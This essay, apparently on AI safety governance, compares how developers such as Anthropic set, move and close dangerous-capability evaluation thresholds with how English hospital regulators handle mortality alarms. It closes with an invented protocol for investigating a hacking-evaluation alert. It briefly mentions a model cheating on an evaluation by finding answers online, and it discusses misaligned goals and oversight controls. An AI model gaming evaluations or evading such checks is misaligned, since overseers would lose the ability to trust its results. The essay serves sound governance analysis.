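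The timing looks convenient, but the change raised the threshold for one danger and lowered it for the other. A model that met the old threshold also required a written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic moved that concern to a separate, lower threshold, which it believes several of its past models would meet, and published a new assessment of this risk for Mythos Preview. A good way to make such a change is to judge the next model by both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see whether the change affected the answer.

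### Why progress sped up

To see whether AI was speeding up its own development, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared how fast its models had improved before and after a chosen date. The trend steepened with Mythos Preview. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen. Most of that range is above the doubling set as the new threshold, but the threshold counts only acceleration that AI has caused.

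Anthropic gave several reasons to think that AI had not caused it:

- People who had worked on the main advances told Anthropic that the models then available hadn't helped them much.
- The bend reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution came from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as a result, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
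- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The point about timing is sound, but it raises the same question about older models. The interviews do test the explanation, but outsiders can't check them because the details of the advances are secret, though Anthropic gave some external reviewers more information. The check on early claims has the same flaw as the survey follow-up. Anthropic investigated claims of large AI contributions, but not projects where nobody had claimed one. It acknowledged some selection bias.

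Anthropic also treated good and bad news from the same kind of measurement differently. In the February risk report, it listed fairly steady progress among its evidence that research was not accelerating, although it had low confidence in the estimate. In April it argued that if the trend shows no acceleration, AI is probably not causing any, whereas an upward bend needs investigation. But a steady trend could also hide an AI contribution if research was getting harder and AI was making up the difference, so by that logic the steady result needed investigating too.

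By August Anthropic was reporting early signs of acceleration and believed that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also using Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model heavily for its own coding and agentic work. These reports make "human research" a weaker default explanation for the next change in the trend, though they don't show that the April explanation was wrong. They also support METR's point that AI can speed up research well before it replaces the researchers.

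Outside review is most useful when a conclusion depends on evidence that only the company can see. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

### The virology line that moved

In one of Anthropic's biology trials, people with PhD-level training use a model to help write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders check 18 critical points, and any one failure would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had set an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The averages so far were 8.4 failures with Claude Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

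Two months later, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which was past the old threshold but well short of the new one. Anthropic gave only the new threshold in its account of this trial.

Lowering the threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 was probably correct. Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold, so Anthropic didn't make the change to excuse a result it already had. The new threshold also corresponds better to danger. If each of the 18 critical points fails independently 25% of the time, which gives an average of 4.5, only about one protocol in 180 has no critical failure (0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006). At 10%, which gives an average of 1.8, about one in seven has none. The Mythos Preview results are consistent with this, because even the best of the 12 participants' protocols had two critical failures. Their average of 4.3 was also so close to 4.5 that chance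 could have put it on either side.

But Anthropic had called the old threshold a signal of growing capability, which makes it much like an alert threshold, while the new one is closer to an alarm. Anthropic could have kept both. Mythos Preview would then have triggered an alert, and people would have argued in public about what 4.3 failures meant.

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to cross the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set, the point at which the tasks can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic soon dropped this set too, leaving it out for Mythos Preview because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored the tasks. The concerns may well be justified, and Anthropic wrote that these tests had played only a very limited role. But if the concerns are serious, they also make earlier models' low scores less reassuring.

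Anthropic also had to interpret its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new ones. The company accepted that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, by making people more productive in general. It took the threshold to mean help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably reword the policy. This interpretation is sensible, since a good search engine might satisfy the literal one, and it resembles the wording of an earlier version of the policy. Testers could also measure this kind of help. Anthropic would have treated a top rating from at least a third of its expert testers as a sign that the model might have the capability, but no expert gave one.

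A cleaner example is a trial of creative biology with Opus 4.6. Anthropic registered in advance that it would need to see both a significant difference from a control group and at least some participants succeeding completely. People using the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the expert graders didn't broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. Anthropic didn't have to explain away the higher score, because it had already decided that a higher average alone would not be enough.

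### A reassuring score that Anthropic overruled

Anthropic has also reinterpreted a result in the cautious direction. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it ran a trial in which participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. The threshold for stricter safeguards was 2.8, so the model counted as safe on this test. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

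Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The average of 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. That margin alone puts the ratio anywhere between about 2.0 and 3.0, so the trial couldn't show which side of the line the model was on. Biosecurity experts who questioned the model over three days had also found substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Developers more often doubt scores on the dangerous side of the line, but here Anthropic doubted a score on the safe side and took on the burden of stricter safeguards.

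## What should happen after an alarm

Staff at the CQC, the hospital regulator, first checked whether quirks in the records or the mix of patients explained each mortality alert. If they didn't, staff asked the trust for more information, which in many cases explained the alert. Otherwise the trust might review its own care and send back an improvement plan, which the CQC's regional teams often monitored. Every quarter the CQC published a list of the alerts it had closed and why. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, most alerts didn't reappear once the trust had enough time to improve, though regression to the mean would often have the same effect.

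### What trusts found when they looked

Cecil and colleagues read the CQC's files on 204 Imperial alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had pursued 154 of them. The median case closed 23 weeks after the alert letter, so with the 15-week wait for the letter, a typical alert took almost nine months to get from signal to closure. These were the trusts' own explanations:

| Explanation | Alerts |
|---|---|
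| Problems with care | 51 |
| Problems with both care and coding | 55 |
| Coding only | 22 |
| Patient mix only | 3 |
| No improvement needed | 17 |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 |

Trusts found coding problems behind 77 of the alerts, or half. In 55 of those cases, they also found problems with care. A confirmed coding error is therefore a poor reason to stop investigating, and Mid Staffordshire made the mistake of stopping there. In 38 cases, the trust thought its failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Trusts have an incentive to play down such effects, but almost any close review finds some fault.

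The CQC was less likely to pursue an alert if the trust had already had one for the same condition in the previous 12 months (44% against 79%). Some of these repeats probably overlapped with a case that was still open. Trusts also blamed care for repeated alerts less often than for single ones (52% against 75%). Perhaps repeated alerts tend to come from a lasting quirk in the data or the patients, or perhaps trusts get better at explaining them away. It's impossible to tell from the files, because 62% of them didn't record why the CQC had pursued the alert or dropped it.

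There is little research on how hospital staff react to an alert. Cecil and colleagues knew of no published work on what hospitals do with warnings from commercial monitoring software. They think Imperial alerts are easier to investigate than a high death rate for a whole hospital, because each alert concerns one condition or procedure. The trusts' findings were specific enough to act on, such as late antibiotics, slow access to CT scans and thin medical cover at weekends. By the time the cases closed, 77% had an action plan that the CQC accepted. In 13 cases where care was at fault, the CQC judged the trust's plan incomplete or found no timescale in it.

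### Deadlines in the national clinical audits

National clinical audits compare hospitals' results for particular conditions and treatments. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions them, and HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025) contains the rules for following up hospitals that stand out. A result more than 2 standard deviations from the expected value is an alert. The audit team tells the hospital's lead clinician, who should look into it, and in England the CQC hears about it only if it concerns deaths. A result more than 3 standard deviations away is an alarm, which starts a timetable:

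| Step | Who acts | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Send the data to the hospital and ask for errors or explanations | Audit's clinical lead | 5 |
| Reply in writing | Hospital's lead clinician | 25 |
| Decide whether the alarm stands | Audit's clinical lead | 20 |
| Write to the chief executive and notify the CQC, NHS England and HQIP | Audit team | 5 |
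| Name the hospital publicly | Audit team | On the report's publication date |

It can therefore take 65 working days, or 13 weeks, for the chief executive to get the letter. That is slow, but several of the rules would have been useful in 2007. The audit team cancels the alarm only if the original data were wrong and the corrected data no longer cross the line. Any other explanation the hospital gives appears next to the result. The audit team doesn't delay publication while the hospital investigates, and if the hospital never replies, the team publishes that fact. A hospital that submits no data gets the same treatment as one with an alarm, so it can't avoid scrutiny by withholding its figures.

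The rules are weaker on the investigation itself. The CQC wants "a degree of independence" but doesn't otherwise prescribe how a trust should investigate, and nothing in the timetable protects patients during the 13 weeks. In October 2025 HQIP also barred trusts from disclosing their outlier status before the audit's report comes out. This keeps an unchecked figure from leaking and causing a scandal, but patients have to wait for the information. A newer category, the persistent outlier, covers trusts that stay above the line. HQIP's *What are outliers?* defines it as a trust with an alarm on the same measure in the latest four quarters and in the four before them.

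### An order for the investigation

Mohammed Mohammed, who later co-wrote the Birmingham report on the HSMR at Mid Staffordshire, proposed with colleagues that investigators should consider the possible causes of a high death rate in a fixed order:

1. Data: whether the hospital has recorded deaths and diagnoses correctly.
2. Patient mix: whether its patients were sicker than the formula assumes.
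3. Structure: whether it has enough staff, beds and equipment.
4. Process: whether patients got the right treatment in time.
5. Individual: whether a particular doctor or nurse is at fault.

The order is fair to staff, because investigators don't blame a person until they have considered everything else. It would have worked well for the West Sussex family doctors whose patients often lived in nursing homes. But a hospital can spend too long on the first step, as Mid Staffordshire did when it spent months on its data while the trouble lay in structure and process. It would be safer to start the other steps after a few days, even if the data check hasn't finished, because investigators can count the nurses on a ward without waiting for records to be recoded.

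Only checks of the data and the patient mix can show that an alarm was false. A shortage of nurses may explain a high death rate without making the hospital safe.

The list carries over to AI evaluations fairly well, though this is an inference. Data problems include leaked answers, cheating and faulty grading. Patient mix corresponds to the mix of tasks, and structure to the tools, time and computing power the model had. If a model succeeded only because it had unusually good tools, that explains the score just as short staffing explains deaths, but attackers could use the same tools. Process corresponds to how the model solved the tasks, and the last item to the model's underlying ability. Leaving ability until last amounts to presuming the model harmless. Such a presumption rightly protects a doctor's reputation, but it is hard to justify for a model when a missed danger is far worse than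 a false alarm, so protective measures shouldn't wait until investigators reach the end of the list.

### The maternity signal system

England's newest system handles this problem better. In 2022 an inquiry into deaths at the East Kent trust's maternity units recommended an early-warning system, and in December 2025 NHS England began to introduce the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) across the country. MOSS uses a CUSUM chart for each maternity unit to track full-term stillbirths and deaths of full-term babies within 28 days of birth. The data update daily, and the chart is designed to detect at least a doubling of the expected rate.

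NHS England says an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real, and a red signal a 99% chance. If these are ordinary confidence levels, that description is too strong, because the chance that a signal is real also depends on how many units have a problem.

After either signal, the unit's senior doctors, midwives and managers have eight working days to complete a "critical safety check" of the labour ward. A trust executive must approve the check, and the regional NHS team must receive it even if the check found nothing wrong. After a red signal, someone from outside the trust must also challenge the findings. Units must practise the check at least once a year.

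This design is different because staff check whether the ward is safe now, without anyone first having to decide whether the signal was right or whether the deaths could have been prevented. The NHS England (2025) form includes a question about whether any of the deaths were unavoidable, but staff must do the check whatever they answer. An AI developer could likewise make sure that a model is properly contained before anyone argues about whether it has the capability.

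NHS England also chose not to adjust the signals for ethnicity or deprivation. Its *Annex 5* explains that the adjustment could hide real problems and that the available data wouldn't support it. Signals also aren't adjusted for babies' congenital conditions, so units attached to heart surgery centres may get more false alarms. Leaving out these adjustments is sensible when a signal leads to eight days of checking, but it would be unfair if a signal led to public blame. The chart resets after a red signal so that it can detect the next increase quickly, but *Annex 3* warns that a reset doesn't mean the unit has solved its problems.

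Evidence that the system works is still thin. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) cites a retrospective analysis in which MOSS would have produced signals at units that later had serious incidents. Like the test of the stroke chart on Mid Staffordshire, this analysis looked at known failures, so the false alarm rate remains unknown. HTN's *NHS England to roll-out system to detect potential safety issues on maternity* (2025), an article about the launch, reports one favourable opinion, from a senior midwife at a pilot site in Cambridge who said that the check brought the team together and made it focus on where care could improve.

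One of the first publicly reported signals came from East Kent itself. Norman reports in *Multiple stillbirths at troubled hospital trust* that the trust had 27 stillbirths in 12 months, 13 of them at full term, and that these triggered a MOSS alert at its hospital in Margate. The trust commissioned an outside review. According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026), a review that seems to be the same one found that eight babies might have survived with better care. It also found recurring weaknesses in how staff managed high-risk pregnancies, assessed women on arrival and monitored babies' growth.

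So this alert was right, and the trust accepted the findings and apologised. But another seven stillbirths followed the review, three in a single month, and the trust has ordered a review of those too. It isn't known whether better care would have prevented them. Helen Gittos, whose baby died at the trust in 2014, told Norman that the earlier inquiry had called for fundamental change, "not checklists and action plans", and that families had seen checklists and plans instead.

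### Making an alarm hard to dismiss

Mid Staffordshire settled on an explanation within days and then defended it. A developer can reduce the risk of doing the same by listing the possible explanations for a high score, and the results expected under each, before anyone investigates it. For example, if the score is high because answers leaked, the model should do much worse on new tasks. Writing the list takes an hour or two. It will miss some faults, such as the task that AISI accidentally made impossible, which nobody would have thought to list. People therefore need to be able to add explanations later, but they should have to test these on new data.

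The burden of proof should be on whoever wants to close the alarm. At Mid Staffordshire, it fell in practice on the regulator. Closing an alarm properly can take more evidence than people expect. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 63% of alarms were true, and the developer did best to act whenever the probability of danger was above 2%. Lowering that probability from 63% to 2% takes evidence about 84 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A harmless model stays below the alert line on a rerun 97.5% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, so a clean rerun is only about five times as likely to come from a harmless model. The developer would therefore need three clean reruns, each with new tasks. The drawback is that some harmless models will stay restricted because nobody can prove they are harmless.

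Deadlines would have helped with the letter about aneurysm deaths, which the trust never answered, and with the Birmingham study, which arrived four months late. But a deadline needs a default outcome, or people can miss it without consequence. The natural default is to treat the alarm as valid. Short deadlines can also lead to careless checks, and some evaluations take weeks to repeat.

Protective measures during the checks make deadlines easier to enforce. At Mid Staffordshire, managers faced few consequences for delay, while patients went on using the emergency department. If a developer can't release or widely use a model until it has dealt with an alarm, it has a strong reason to investigate quickly. These measures are also the most burdensome safeguard on the list, because they impose most of the burden of a false alarm immediately, though that burden is smallest before release.

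In its survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers were worrying, which is the clearest case for giving reassuring results equal scrutiny. Checking everything could double the work, but a random sample is often enough. If one in ten quiet results is wrong, checking 22 of them at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. Random audits of models or hospitals that raised no alarm also show whether the alarm threshold is in the right place, as the regulator's random inspections did. Most of these audits will find nothing, so they are easy to cut when budgets are tight.

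Mid Staffordshire's doctors were far too lenient when they reviewed deaths at their own hospital. Using outside reviewers fixes this only if they can publish their findings, because otherwise the organisation can ignore them. Publishing is riskier in AI than in hospitals because, for example, a full account of how a model broke into a browser would help attackers. Reviewers therefore have to accept some redaction. There are also few people qualified to do this work.

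Finally, a public log makes it harder to treat each alert in isolation or forget the last one. It would also show when somebody has switched a test off. After hospitals complained about unreliable coding, the Imperial team withheld alerts for some groups of patients, including those having a common procedure to open blocked heart arteries. That may have been justified, but a log would let outsiders ask whether the coding improved and the alerts resumed. The main drawback is bad publicity, which could make staff reluctant to record alerts. Publishing every alert on a fixed date, including those where no problem was found, would make each entry less newsworthy.

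### The case against rigid rules

These procedures could turn into paperwork that staff complete without thinking about the problem, which is close to Gittos's complaint about East Kent. Strict consequences also tempt developers to raise the alert line or run fewer tests, and a procedure for handling alerts can't help if those changes prevent the alert. Judgement is also sometimes better than the rule. Anthropic was right to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model had scored on the safe side of the line.

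These are good reasons not to fix in advance what the evidence means, but much weaker reasons for leaving open who decides, by when, and what happens in the meantime. Managers at Mid Staffordshire had plenty of room for judgement and used it to close alarms. The Opus 4 case also suggests that anyone with a serious concern should be able to raise the level of caution on judgement alone, but that lowering it should require the full procedure.

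### What AI developers do now

By this standard, current arrangements for closing alarms are weak. At OpenAI, the leaders who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice would also bear the commercial cost of an alarm, although a board committee oversees them.

According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, the new governance section in Google's latest framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside parties "as needed", but the section doesn't detail when or how. Anthropic has gone further by committing to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

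But Anthropic had a veto over publication of METR's pilot review, and even an unused veto makes reviews less informative. If a company arranges ten reviews and suppresses the two worst, readers see eight fairly good ones and can't tell that any are missing. Reviewers who want to be invited back may also soften their wording. Hospitals cannot veto the clinical audits, which publish a trust's result whether or not the trust agrees.

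METR's case is unusual mainly because the public knows the terms. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside assessors access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. They suggest giving the public a redacted version and the board, and sometimes a regulator, the full one. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would stop a developer from citing an old clearance for a model it has since retrained.

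While outside review is voluntary, taking away the veto would lead some developers to invite no reviewers. Hospitals don't have that option, because a missing audit submission counts as an alarm. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI developers.

### A worked example

The following protocol is an illustration with an invented developer and invented results, and no company is known to use it. It continues the earlier example, in which a model succeeds in 32 of 200 trials of a hacking evaluation with a standard of 10%.

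| Working day | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluation lead | Records the score in a permanent log; it is above the alert line of 28.5 successes |
| 0 | Safety officer | Freezes access to the model at its current level |
| 1 | Evaluation lead | Lists three explanations (leaked answers, cheating and chance) and a test for each |
| 2–5 | Checker from another team | Reads the transcripts of all 200 trials, including the failures |
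| 6–10 | Evaluation lead | Runs 800 trials on new tasks |
| 10 | Safety officer | Raises the alarm, blocks release, restricts internal use to closely monitored work and calls in the outside reviewer |
| 11–20 | Outside reviewer | Repeats some of the trials, tries stronger elicitation and writes a report |
| 21–25 | Safety team | Corrects factual errors in the report and finishes the safeguards |
| 26–29 | Outside reviewer | Tests the safeguards |
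| 30 | Board's safety committee | Closes the alarm as confirmed and publishes the log entry and the report, with dangerous details removed |

If the developer misses a deadline, the restrictions stay in place, and an alert that is still unresolved on day 10 becomes an alarm.

The developer fixed the rule for the 800 new trials before running them. With 65 successes or fewer, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, and the alert closes. With 106 or more, the score is over 3 standard errors above the standard, and the alert becomes an alarm. With a number in between, the freeze stays in place until the developer has better evidence, and the outside reviewer decides what evidence would count. The model succeeds 112 times, or 14%, which is 3.8 standard errors above the standard.

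The rule often fails to clear models that are only slightly below the limit. A model with a true rate of 7% would be cleared about nine times in ten, but one with a true rate of 9% only about one time in five. The whole process takes six weeks, about two weeks longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first public warning about the model. But a model that passes the rerun is delayed by only two weeks.

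The checker's work on days 2 to 5 shows why the checker should read the failures as well as the successes. In five of the 32 successes, the model had found the answer online, and it fails all five when the checker repeats them without internet access. If the checker had read only the successes, the count would have fallen to 27, below the alert line, and the developer could have closed the alert in good faith, with a true explanation for the correction. But the checker also finds four failures in which the model's attack had worked and the grading software had rejected it, which brings the corrected count to 31 and keeps the alert open.
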